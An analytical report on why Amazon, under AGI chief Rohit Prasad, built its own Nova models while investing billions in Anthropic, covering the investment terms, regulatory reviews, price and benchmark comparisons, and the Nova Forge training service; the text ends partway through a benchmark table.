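# Rohit Prasad on why Amazon builds its own AI models while investing in Anthropic

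## Amazon's two routes into AI models, 2023 to November 2024

Rohit Prasad is a speech scientist who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) group from 2023 until the end of 2025. AGI usually means an AI system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, but the group's practical task was to build large AI models that Amazon could use in its own products and sell to other companies. Over the same period, Amazon put billions of dollars into Anthropic, a San Francisco company whose Claude models compete with the ones Prasad's group was building. Interviewers asked Prasad why Amazon was doing both. Understanding his answers requires some knowledge of how Amazon sells AI, what it had agreed with Anthropic, and how its own models had fared before it launched a new family, Amazon Nova, in December 2024.

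### Prasad and the AGI group

Prasad had worked on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, since 2013 and was its head scientist when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amazon responded by setting up the AGI group. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, described the effort as part of a scramble to develop a competitive large language model (a model that reads and writes text). Amazon also hoped that such a model would revive Alexa, and former Alexa executives filled almost all of the group's leadership posts. Krystal Hu of Reuters (2023) wrote in *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'* that Prasad now reported directly to the chief executive, Andy Jassy.

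### Foundation models, Bedrock and Trainium

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which developers can build many different applications. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by US Federal Trade Commission staff of internal documents from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model; Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, for Llama 3. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model with smaller and more selective data, such as people's rankings of its answers. The study also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion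 in 2025 and 2026. Very few companies can pay for that alone, so AI developers looked to the large cloud companies for money and computers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power and software. Its Amazon Bedrock service gives customers access to foundation models from several developers, including Amazon and Anthropic. Companies can use these models in their products without training their own. Their software sends a request to Bedrock, which runs the chosen model on Amazon's machines and returns the answer. The delivery company DoorDash uses Bedrock for the models behind its voice assistant. Customers can also fine-tune some models with their own private data.

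Trainium is Amazon's own line of chips for training and running AI models, an alternative to Nvidia's expensive chips. A sister line, Inferentia, is for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Amazon's chips are meant to compete on price. In *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important*, Colvin and Robison (2023) quoted Brad Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who argued that AWS would win customers if it could offer Anthropic's models at a third of the cost of hosting OpenAI's, a hypothetical figure. Jassy had told investors he was optimistic that developers would eventually build many foundation models on AWS chips, and for that Amazon needed a leading developer to use them.

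### The Anthropic investments

The first deal dates from September 2023. Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, and Anthropic made several commitments in return:

- AWS would become its primary cloud provider for critical work, including safety research and the development of future models.
- It would build, train and run those models on Trainium and Inferentia, and help Amazon design later versions of the chips.
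- It would offer future generations of Claude on Bedrock over the long term, with early access for AWS customers to features for customizing the models.

Amazon's own engineers would also be able to build Claude into the company's products.

Amazon paid Anthropic $1.25 billion at the outset and $2.75 billion in March 2024. *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings* (Day and Metz, 2024) reported that the second payment completed the original deal. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon bought two convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case without voting rights. Amazon gained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but the supply of computing, the listing on Bedrock and the licence to use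 Claude inside Amazon were all non-exclusive. Anthropic sold the same models through Google's cloud, and Google had also invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to the FTC.

The CMA considered whether these rights gave Amazon "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under UK merger law. It lacked jurisdiction either way, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the CMA found no basis for saying that the two companies together held 25% of any relevant UK market. It therefore did not have to decide the question, and its decision is weak evidence of how much influence Amazon had.

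On November 22, 2024, Amazon announced a further $4 billion investment in Anthropic, bringing its total to $8 billion, Scott Nover reported for GZERO Media. Anthropic now named AWS its primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider. Amazon said that only AWS customers could fine-tune each new Claude model with their own data for a limited period after its release. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, called the response from customers using Claude on Bedrock "remarkable". Less than two weeks later, Amazon launched Nova, which those customers could use instead of Claude.

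### How Amazon profits when Claude does well

Amazon gains most visibly from its stake. If Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do Amazon's notes and shares, and accounting rules let Amazon count some of the increase as profit before it sells anything. Fortune (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from the Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the $8 billion that Amazon had committed by November 2024. Of that gain, $12.3 billion came from revaluing the holding after a new funding round. These gains are on paper, and the stake does not give Amazon control of Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic's preliminary filing for a stock market listing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% of its stock, generally without votes.

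Amazon also earns money from what Anthropic spends on computing. In the first deal, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on AWS, as much as Amazon was investing. FTC staff called this arrangement "circular spending" and found it in all three partnerships they studied. The investor provides cash, the developer returns much of it as payment for cloud services, and the investor keeps its stake. Amazon still has to buy chips, buildings and electricity to provide those services, so the returned money is not all profit. But part of what Amazon is really providing is computing capacity, and the staff suggested that cloud companies may have used the arrangement to limit their potential losses. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

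At least one company in the study said publicly that its investment and the cloud commitment were separate and that separate teams had negotiated them. But internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. The FTC withheld the names, so neither the public statement nor the list can be attributed to Amazon. The sums grew, and by 2026 Anthropic had committed at least $110 billion to AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

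Cloud companies also sell Claude to other companies through their own services and keep part of the price, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic books the full amount as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' account of Anthropic's IPO filing, although those figures cover every cloud company, not just AWS. When Amazon announced a further investment in 2026, it said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS.

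Amazon also had a defensive reason to invest in Anthropic. The Decoder noted in 2024 that Microsoft had an exclusive arrangement with OpenAI and was winning many AI customers with it. AWS was the largest cloud company, but it needed to offer a model comparable to OpenAI's, and Claude was the best one available to it. These reasons for investing did not depend on Amazon having a good model of its own.

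### Titan, Olympus and a video model

Amazon had started building its own models before it invested in Anthropic. In April 2023 Jassy announced an in-house family of models named Titan in his annual letter to shareholders. The letter called large language models "core to setting Amazon up to invent in every area" of its business (Fortune, 2023). Amazon sold Titan through Bedrock alongside Claude. The Information, a technology news site, wrote in November 2023 that Titan had had a "rough start", and Colvin and Robison judged a few weeks later that no model on AWS, Amazon's own or anyone else's, had matched the range of OpenAI's GPT-4.

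Accounts of what came next come only from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources. They are not statements by Prasad, and Amazon did not confirm them. In November 2023 Hu reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Prasad's team was training a much larger model, codenamed Olympus. It reportedly had 2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with a reported 1 trillion for GPT-4. The same people said Amazon was pursuing the project because AWS's business customers wanted top-performing models and Amazon believed that homegrown ones would make its cloud more attractive. Amazon declined to comment. The Information inferred from Olympus that Amazon ultimately did not want to depend on others for key technology that it sold to cloud customers.

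The rivalry with Anthropic became explicit in March 2024, the week Amazon completed its first $4 billion investment in the company. In *Amazon scrambles for its place in the AI race*, Alex Heath of The Verge reported that Prasad's group aimed to outperform the latest Claude models by the middle of that year. He reported that Olympus had "hundreds of billions" of parameters, well short of Hu's 2 trillion. Either the design had changed or one set of sources was wrong, which is a reason to treat the technical details with caution. Heath's sources said that Anthropic's models were far better than anything Amazon had made, and that product teams, including some within AWS, were switching to Claude for the time being. "Claude competes with us and makes us nervous," one insider said. The team behind Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, had no plan to switch.

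Amazon spokesperson Matt Lambert told Heath on the record that "there will be no single model that works best for every use case" and that the company wanted to let customers and its own teams choose between Amazon's models and those of other developers. Heath instead concluded that Amazon saw the most capable language models as core technology it had to own, even at the risk of conflict with its largest AI investment.

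By mid-2024, Amazon had still not released Olympus. In August, Reuters reported that Amazon had turned to Claude for its overhaul of Alexa, and the FTC staff cited that report in their study. The choice of Claude was awkward for a group that Amazon had created partly to revive Alexa.

The codename Olympus appeared again in late November 2024, when Kevin McLaughlin and Anissa Gardizy of The Information reported that it now referred to a model that could process images and video as well as text. They cited one person with direct knowledge of the model and two who had spoken with Amazon about its plans. Customers would be able to search a video archive with a simple text request, such as one for a winning basketball shot. According to *Amazon develops video-focused AI system "Olympus" to compete with rivals*, The Decoder's summary of the report, Amazon hoped the emphasis on images would make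 up for the model's shortcomings in text and complex problem-solving, where it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. In their headline, the reporters described the model as a hedge against Amazon's reliance on Anthropic, about a week after Amazon had doubled its investment in the company.

### Competing with a company Amazon part-owns

Building its own models as a hedge cost Amazon money and could reduce its other income. If a Bedrock customer switched from Claude to an Amazon model, Amazon would no longer have to share the revenue with Anthropic. But Amazon would have paid to develop the model, and Anthropic, in which it held a stake, would have lost a sale. Whether Amazon gained overall would depend on how many customers its own models could win, and up to November 2024 few people thought highly of them, even among Amazon's staff.

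Cloud companies disagreed in private about whether to build their own models while investing in a partner's. The FTC staff found that executives at one company had agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense, given what they had already invested in their partner. At least one company took the opposite view and described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The staff again withheld the companies' names.

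Amazon said little in public to explain why it was building its own models while investing in Anthropic. Lambert's answer about choice explains why Bedrock should carry models from many developers, but AWS could have offered a wide choice without making any of them. When the CMA closed its case in September 2024, an Amazon spokesperson said that the investment helped to "spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. That was a reason to fund Anthropic, but not to build models in-house. So when Prasad began giving interviews about Nova, the obvious question was why Amazon would compete with a company it part-owned.

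## The reasons Prasad gave when Nova was launched, December 2024

Amazon launched Nova on December 3, 2024, at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Prasad spoke to Sharon Goldman of Fortune the same day. Six days later he took questions from Jeremy Kahn, also of Fortune, on stage in San Francisco. Both asked him why Amazon had not left model-building to Anthropic, and he gave them different answers.

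### The original models

In its launch release, Amazon (2024) announced six Nova models. Four generate text. Nova Micro accepts only text as input, while Lite, Pro and Premier also accept images and video. Canvas generates images, and Reel generates six-second videos. Premier was meant to be the most capable, but Amazon was still training it and planned to release it in early 2025. The other five went on sale through Bedrock immediately. Nova replaced Titan, and Garman told analysts that week that the improvement was large enough to deserve a new brand, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman Q&A*.

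### What Prasad told Goldman and Kahn

Goldman (2024), in *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*, asked why Amazon had not turned to Anthropic to build the new models. Prasad replied that teams inside Amazon had "urgent" needs, and gave video as an example. Prime Video wanted to make recaps of past seasons, which requires a model that can interpret video, and Amazon's advertising business wanted a model that could generate video. Prasad said that, to the best of his knowledge, Anthropic did not offer video generation. He also stressed that Amazon wanted its customers to be able to choose among models from different vendors.

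Prasad gave the second interview on December 9 at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s top AI exec says industry concerns*, reported that he also dismissed talk there that language models had stopped improving. Kahn began by asking what had taken Amazon so long. "I thought it was very fast," Prasad answered in Fortune's recording of the session. He said he could see "thousands" of AI applications under development inside Amazon (the launch release had quoted him as saying about 1,000). He had noticed that their teams used very different models because their applications had different needs, which was why Nova was a family of six. He said cost mattered more as teams moved from experiments to large-scale use, and that Nova was 75% less expensive than the best comparable models on Bedrock. Users also disliked waiting, he said, so Amazon had made the models fast.

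Kahn then asked directly why Amazon built its own models when it had a close relationship with Anthropic, whose models were very capable. "First, we love Anthropic," Prasad said, adding that customers want choice. Amazon's stores carry a wide selection of goods, and AWS sells several databases because no single one suits everybody. Prasad said the same was proving true of foundation models, and that the Anthropic partnership and Nova both gave customers more choice.

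Kahn next mentioned reports of tension between Microsoft and OpenAI, and asked whether Anthropic wanted more computing power than Amazon could provide and what Amazon needed from Anthropic in return. Prasad said the partnership was going well and that there was "nothing more to state". The question about computing power was fair, because Nova and Claude both need Amazon's computers, and capacity used for one is not available to the other.

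Asked about energy later in the session, Prasad mentioned Trainium and returned to cost. He expected every application in the world to use inference as a building block, which would require the price of each request to fall a long way. Customers were asking for that.

### Does wanting choice mean building a model?

The choice argument starts with the claim that customers like choice, and Amazon had some evidence for it. Jassy said in his re:Invent keynote, which Chiang transcribed almost word for word in *Think in Context*, that Amazon had let its own developers pick whichever models they liked. He had expected nearly all of them to choose Claude, which he called the best-performing family of models in the world for the past year or so. Many did, but others used Meta's Llama, Amazon's own models or models their teams had built. Amazon's developers are not typical customers, and some may have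 had reasons to use an in-house product. Still, Jassy was describing a result he hadn't expected, which makes it more persuasive than the general claim alone.

Customers' demand for several models is a reason for AWS to sell several, which it was already doing when Lambert gave much the same answer in March. The week Nova launched, Amazon (2024) announced a marketplace with more than 100 additional models in a separate release.

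A new model improves the selection only if it does something the existing models do not, or does what they do faster or at a lower price. To justify building one itself, Amazon would also need a reason to think it could fill that gap better than an outside supplier. Prasad addressed neither point in his answer to Kahn, so the support for both has to come from his comments about cost and speed earlier in the session and his comments to Goldman about video.

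His comparison with Amazon's stores has the same difficulty. Outside merchants sell most of the goods there. In *Amazon’s new AI cloud strategy is ripped straight from the e-commerce playbook*, Del Rey (2024) noted that Amazon adds its own brands when those merchants don't cover a type of product or a price range. So the comparison supports Nova if there was a similar gap. Databases are a closer match, since AWS builds its own and also sells Oracle's. But this precedent shows only that Amazon had competed with its suppliers before, and doesn't give a reason for building Nova.

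More choice also makes it harder for customers to work out which model to use. Garman acknowledged this in his session with analysts, saying that AWS would have to get better at helping customers choose.

### Was Nova really 75% cheaper?

Providers charge for text models by the token, with a higher price for the tokens the model generates than for those the customer sends. The day after the launch, Willison (2024) collected the list prices of the main models in *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs*. At those prices, a million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, would cost $1,440 with Nova Pro ($800 for input and $640 for output) and $6,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3,000 each for input and output). Nova Pro is therefore 76% cheaper in this example, which agrees with Amazon's figure.

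The table applies the same calculation to other models and adds the speeds published by Amazon (2025) in its technical report on Nova.

| Model | On Bedrock in December 2024? | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the million requests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | Yes | $0.035 | $0.14 | $63 | 210 |
| Nova Lite | Yes | $0.06 | $0.24 | $108 | 157 |
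| Nova Pro | Yes | $0.80 | $3.20 | $1,440 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | $0.80 | $4.00 | $1,600 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | $3.00 | $15.00 | $6,000 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | $0.075 | $0.30 | $135 | 190 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | $1.25 | $5.00 | $2,250 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | No | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4,500 | 163 |

Nova Pro was 73% cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for input and 79% cheaper for output, so the total saving drops below 75% when the input is more than eleven times as long as the output. Summarizing a million 10,000-token documents in 200 tokens each would cost $8,640 with Nova Pro and $33,000 with Claude, a saving of 74%, which is slightly less than the "at least 75 percent" in the launch release. Willison also pointed out that models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so comparing prices per token gives only an approximate result.

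Amazon's price claim compared Nova only with the best-performing model on Bedrock in each "intelligence class", a grouping that Amazon defined. Nova Pro was just 10% cheaper than Claude 3.5 Haiku in the example, and 36% cheaper than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bedrock did not carry. Goldman's article described Nova as 75% cheaper than the top industry competitors, a broader claim than Amazon's.

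A price comparison also does not show that the models are equally good. By Amazon's own count, Nova Pro matched or beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 9 of 20 benchmarks and trailed it on the other 11. Amazon counted two scores as equal if their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so Nova Pro's 76.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, counted as equal to Claude's 78.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nova Pro scored 46.9% and Claude 58.0%, a gap too wide to count as equal. Amazon's technical report puts Nova Pro ahead of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku on both tests, so Nova Pro offered performance between that of Anthropic's two models at roughly Haiku's price.

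Whether a customer should choose the cheaper model depends on what mistakes cost. Nova Pro saves $4,560 on the million requests, or less than half a cent each. If it got one more request per thousand wrong than Claude, and each error cost more than $4.56 to fix, the saving would be gone. Goldman reported a similar objection, that developers of reliable applications care more about performance than price. For simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting messages, the cheaper model could easily be the better choice.

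### Did outside suppliers leave a gap?

The other models on Bedrock left a gap on price. Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude 3 Haiku, would have cost $500 for the million requests, against $108 for Nova Lite. Google sold models about as cheap as Nova Lite and Micro, and Willison thought Nova competed mainly with those. But Google is a rival cloud company, and its Gemini models were not available through AWS. Amazon therefore could not add the cheapest good models to its selection, which is a better argument for Nova than the one Prasad gave on stage.

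AWS had other ways to lower the cost. In the keynote where Jassy introduced Nova, Garman announced a Bedrock tool for distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one for a particular task. The smaller model could be up to 75% cheaper to run, the same figure Amazon gave for Nova, and Garman's example used two Llama models from Meta. Distillation suits narrow tasks for which the customer has sample requests, so it would not replace a cheap general-purpose model, but it shows that Amazon could have met part of the demand with other companies' models.

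Prasad credited Nova's low price to "massive invention" by his team. That may be right, but Amazon sets the price and did not publish what the models cost to run, so outsiders could not tell how much of the low price came from efficiency and how much from a lower margin.

The gap in speed was also real among the models on Bedrock. Nova Pro produced 100 tokens a second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57, so a 200-token answer would take about 2 seconds to write instead of 3.5, not counting the wait before the first word. People would notice that difference in a voice assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not on Bedrock, was faster than Nova Pro.

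One of Prasad's two video examples, Prime Video's recaps, requires a model that can interpret video. According to Amazon's technical report, Nova was the first on Bedrock to do so. Willison found that, among the leading developers, only Google and Amazon had such models, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Caylent, an AWS partner, said in the launch release that it had previously combined several techniques and models to interpret video. Nova treated a video as a series of images and ignored the soundtrack, so a recap that relied on dialogue would need a transcript from elsewhere. Even so, video interpretation was the clearest case of a capability that Amazon needed and could not get from a supplier on Bedrock.

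The advertising example is weaker because other companies had video models even though Anthropic did not. Amazon tested Nova Reel against one of them, from Runway. In the week of the Nova launch, Amazon also announced that Bedrock would carry Ray2, a video generator from the startup Luma AI. According to AWS's *Luma AI's Ray2 visual AI model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), Ray2 went on sale on January 23, 2025, and could make clips of up to nine seconds. Bedrock customers therefore had an outside option about seven weeks after Reel's launch. Still, Amazon's advertising team may have needed something sooner, as the word "urgent" suggests, and Jassy said that few video services offered a way for other software to use them.

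### What Jassy and Garman said

Jassy gave a fuller explanation than Prasad, describing three lessons from building AI applications at Amazon. The first was that the cost of computing matters at scale. The second was that a good application needs acceptable speed, a usable interface and safeguards as well as a good model. The third was that developers want different models. He repeated the second lesson two days later in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy reveals AWS’ strategy* (2024), saying that people with a good model often think they have finished when they are about 70% of the way there.

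He then explained why Amazon made its own models. Its developers had asked for lower cost, faster responses, better image and video features, and easier ways to connect models to their own data. Amazon passed these requests to the outside companies whose models it sold. "They're very receptive, but they're busy," Jassy said, giving this as one reason Amazon had kept working on its own models. GeekWire reported the same explanation and added that Amazon had developed Nova for internal use before deciding to sell it.

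This fills a gap in Prasad's answer to Kahn. Anthropic had many customers and its own research plans, and it had no obligation to put Amazon's requests first. Amazon's chief executive can tell a team that reports to him to do so. Jassy did not name any supplier that had turned down a request, or say how long Amazon had waited, so the claim is hard to check. Still, it is a reason for Amazon to build its own models, whereas customers' liking for variety is only a reason to offer a range of models.

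Garman was more reserved. The day before the launch, Kantrowitz asked him in *AWS CEO Q&A* why a company so good at running data centers did not have a leading model of its own. Garman replied that AWS's core competency was providing computing power, and that it was a mistake to look for one model that would be best at everything. "Maybe someday", he said, Amazon would spend more time on its own models. Amazon announced six of them the next day, so he was probably protecting the announcement, and Kantrowitz noted that he "danced a bit around Nova". Garman described the Anthropic investment as a good bet on a strong team that would also help Amazon improve its chips.

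Prasad came closer to identifying a gap in his keynote. He said customers still found it surprisingly hard to get the right mix of ability, speed and cost, because the smartest models were often too slow and expensive and the cheap ones weren't capable enough. He said this to introduce the distillation tool, but it describes the gap for Nova equally well.

### Two outside readings: dependence and commodity

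Goldman wrote that Amazon did not want to be "beholden to Anthropic or any other third party", a reason no Amazon executive had given her. It also wanted to drive down the price of AI for its cloud customers, which would be harder if it had only Anthropic's models to sell. The Information had reached a similar conclusion about Olympus a year earlier. Jassy's remark about busy suppliers fits this reading, since it describes a company waiting on others for things it needs, but he presented the problem as the suppliers' workload rather than Amazon's lack of control.

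Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued in a passage that Goldman quoted that AWS expected AI to be so important that it "won't, in the end, be special at all". Stratechery's summary of his article makes the same point about the whole keynote. If models became a commodity, a product that buyers treat as interchangeable, customers would choose them by price and convenience, and AWS has long competed on both. Customers would care less about getting the most capable model and more about getting an adequate one cheaply from the cloud company they already used. Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Nova foundation models in commoditization play* gives the same interpretation of the launch.

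In these interviews, Prasad talked about choice, cost, speed and unmet needs. He did not say that Amazon feared relying on Anthropic or expected models to become interchangeable.

The two readings are also in tension. If models become interchangeable, depending on Anthropic is not very dangerous, because Amazon could switch to another supplier. Dependence is a serious problem only if the best models stay scarce, and in that case a cheap model that trails Claude on most benchmarks gives limited protection. Nova, as launched in December 2024, made more sense as a bet that models would become interchangeable, because its prices were low and Jassy openly admitted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model in Nova Pro's class. Amazon's $8 billion commitment to Anthropic was the opposite bet, as Kantrowitz suggested to Garman, since the stake is worth most if leading models remain special. Amazon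 may have wanted to be covered in both cases. Prasad would have had little to gain from telling an audience that a partner was a risk, so his silence about dependence is only weak evidence that it played no part.

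## The case for owning the model and the chips, 2025

In December 2024, Prasad defended Nova mainly as a cheaper and faster addition to the models AWS already sold. In 2025 he talked more about work that is much easier with a model Amazon has trained itself, though he did not present this as an answer to why Amazon builds models while investing in Anthropic. He first described using Amazon's own businesses to train models, and later promoted Nova Forge, a service that gives customers access to partly trained versions of Nova. Amazon's chips may be another reason to build models in-house, but Prasad said much less about them.

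### The model factory

In autumn 2025 Prasad spoke in Seattle at the IA Summit, a conference run by the venture capital firm Madrona. He said his team no longer worked on one model at a time and was building a "model factory" to release many models quickly. According to Madrona's *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*, Amazon had released eight Nova models in eight months. Speed required compromises, and GeekWire reported that for each release the team decided which abilities mattered most, such as using software tools or writing code.

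Prasad also said that Amazon was using its internal applications as "reinforcement learning gyms", environments in which a model practices tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In a customer service application, for example, the model might try to process a refund and score well only if the right customer received the right amount. Prasad said that learning in real applications was the fastest way to improve the models and would help them pick up new tasks with little instruction.

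This is a better reason for Amazon to own a model than customers' desire for choice. Amazon runs warehouses, a huge store, an advertising business and a cloud service, and it can use them to train Nova whenever it likes. Few AI developers have anything similar. To train Claude the same way, Amazon would need Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic could then sell the improved model through Google's cloud as well. But Amazon has not published results showing how much the gyms helped. Other developers can also build simulated workplaces, so Amazon's advantage depends on how much better real ones are for training.

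At the summit Prasad repeated the earlier argument about choice, saying there was "no one model that does everything really well". Madrona's account presents Claude and Nova as two options on Bedrock. He also said that getting an application 80% of the way was "super easy" with a foundation model, but that the next 10% was "incredibly hard" because developers had to connect the model to other software and adapt it to their task. Nova Forge was Amazon's attempt to help them with the adaptation.

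### How Nova Forge works

Amazon (2025) announced Forge and four Nova 2 models at re:Invent in December. Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro generate text, Omni generates text and images, and Sonic holds spoken conversations. Prasad explained Forge to John Furrier of theCUBE, a technology video channel, and to Alex Heath, who wrote about it in a column for The Verge.

Prasad told Furrier that companies often try a new model because its test scores look excellent, then find that it disappoints in their own applications. The reason, he said, is that the model lacks knowledge of their business. He found fault with each of the three existing ways to add it:

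- **Fine-tuning a closed model.** The developer keeps the model's parameters private and lets customers make limited adjustments after training is finished. Prasad said this changes the model only "on the edges".
- **Training an open-weight model further.** Customers can change a published model much more deeply, but they rarely have the data that its developer trained it on. Prasad said that adding their own data then causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old skills as it learns new material.
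- **Building a model from scratch.** This gives a company full control, but few can afford the experts, computers and data.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model uses the same parameters for many skills. Training a model only on insurance claims makes it better at claims but can make it worse at arithmetic or French, because nothing in the training preserves those skills. The usual remedy is to mix general material with the new data so that training also covers the old skills. Users of an open-weight model can do this with public text, but they have to guess what mixture its developer used. Prasad is therefore right that further training of open-weight models risks forgetting, though customers can reduce that risk without Amazon's help.

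With Forge, a customer starts from a saved copy of Nova, called a checkpoint, and continues training it in SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building models. The process has four main steps:

1. The customer chooses a checkpoint from pre-training, from post-training (when the model learns to carry out tasks) or from the mid-training stage between them. Prasad told Heath that adding data early works best because the model's "learning capacity is highest" then.
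2. The customer supplies its own data, which AWS converts into tokens.
3. The customer sets the proportions of its own data and of several kinds of data that Amazon has selected. Amazon's share is there to preserve the model's general abilities.
4. AWS runs the training with prepared settings, which Amazon calls recipes. The customer can then add reinforcement learning, using its own scoring rules and its own software as the practice environment.

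Furrier asked what happens when Amazon releases a better Nova. Prasad said customers could reuse their data directly for pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning on examples, but reinforcement learning was harder. Customers gave their feedback on the old model's answers, so it may not be a good guide if the new model answers differently. Prasad's team was still working on this. Until it succeeds, the customers who have customized Nova most deeply will have the most work to redo.

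Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* listed Booking.com, Sony and Reddit among Nova Forge's first customers. Reddit was using Forge to train a model on its content moderation records. One common rule, "Don't be a jerk", is hard to apply without knowing the community. Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, told Heath (2025), in *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter*, that Forge let Reddit own its model's parameters and avoid sending sensitive data to outside model providers. Reddit still depends on AWS to run the training.

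Prasad made Reddit's project sound more advanced than Slowe did. He told Furrier that Reddit used to rely on about six specialized models and had been able to build what it needed with Forge. SiliconANGLE's *Nova Forge aims to close AI’s domain knowledge gap* (2025) presented this as one model having replaced the six. But Slowe described replacing them as a goal. Reddit had run a training job the week before, and he said only that it was "looking really promising".

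### Why Forge needs a model of Amazon's own

The way Forge works suggests a reason for Amazon to build its own models, though Prasad did not give this reason in either interview. A company can offer this kind of training only if it controls the model's checkpoints and training data, or can get both from the company that does. AWS can sell access to Claude without either. To offer a similar service for Claude, it would need Anthropic to let customers train from unfinished versions of its main product and mix in some of Anthropic's training data. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse, since both could help a competitor.

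Amazon could use another developer's model if that developer published or licensed everything needed. But Amazon would then depend on that developer's release schedule, much as Jassy had described it waiting on busy suppliers. Prasad told Heath that Amazon built the Forge service because its own teams had asked for it.

This argument is more specific than the one about choice, because it rests on a product that AWS could not easily have bought. The product's value depends on whether a customized Nova beats the alternatives. A company could instead give Claude the relevant documents with each request, and a stronger general model might then do better than a weaker one trained on the company's data. Neither Prasad nor Slowe gave figures comparing the two approaches. Garman told Axios that customers constantly asked for a model that "actually just understands my data", but they might get that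 result in other ways.

### What Prasad meant by AGI

Prasad's title referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Furrier asked him what he meant by it. He defined AGI as "what you and I can do with computers at an expert level", across many fields. He admitted that this was "not very measurable" but said that was fine, because the real test was whether AI improved people's lives or made companies more profitable. He said physical work would come later, through robotics.

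At the IA Summit, Prasad had described expert-level computer use as a milestone on the way to AGI. By December he was using it as a working definition of AGI. That definition suited what Amazon was building, including Nova Act, a service for creating agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms or testing software.

He also wanted people to think less about "general intelligence" and more about models being "generally intelligent". He said people get a broad education and then specialize at work, and that Forge lets Nova do the same. On this view, a base model has to be good enough to learn a job but need not be the best in the world. That makes Amazon's position easier to defend, but his definition gives no way to tell whether Nova is good enough.

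### Are the benchmarks "real"?

"None of these benchmarks are real," Prasad told Heath before the launch. He said a proper comparison would require every developer to use the same training data and have no access to the test questions. Since neither condition was met, he called the scores "noisy" and said they did not show what models could do.

Keeping test questions hidden matters because a model that saw them during training is partly scored on memory. The demand for identical training data is less convincing. Identical data would help researchers compare training methods, but a customer choosing between two finished models wants to know which works better, and better data is a legitimate reason for one to win.

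Heath called Prasad's view contrarian but also convenient. The previous version of Nova then ranked 79th on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Prasad's complaint about leaked questions applies less to LMArena, because its users write their own questions. He could have objected that voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, or that chat votes are a poor measure of performance on business tasks. But those problems would probably not fully explain such a low ranking. The ranking does not cover Nova 2, which Amazon had not yet released.

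Amazon relied heavily on benchmarks to promote the new models. Its technical report, *Amazon Nova 2*, compares them with Claude, GPT and Gemini on dozens of tests. The table shows a selection of the scores, in percent, and includes Nova Premier, the best first-generation model, for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
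| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 73.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 56.9 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 17.3 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 95.0 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 36.2 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 70.4 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | Customer service using software tools | 38.3 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
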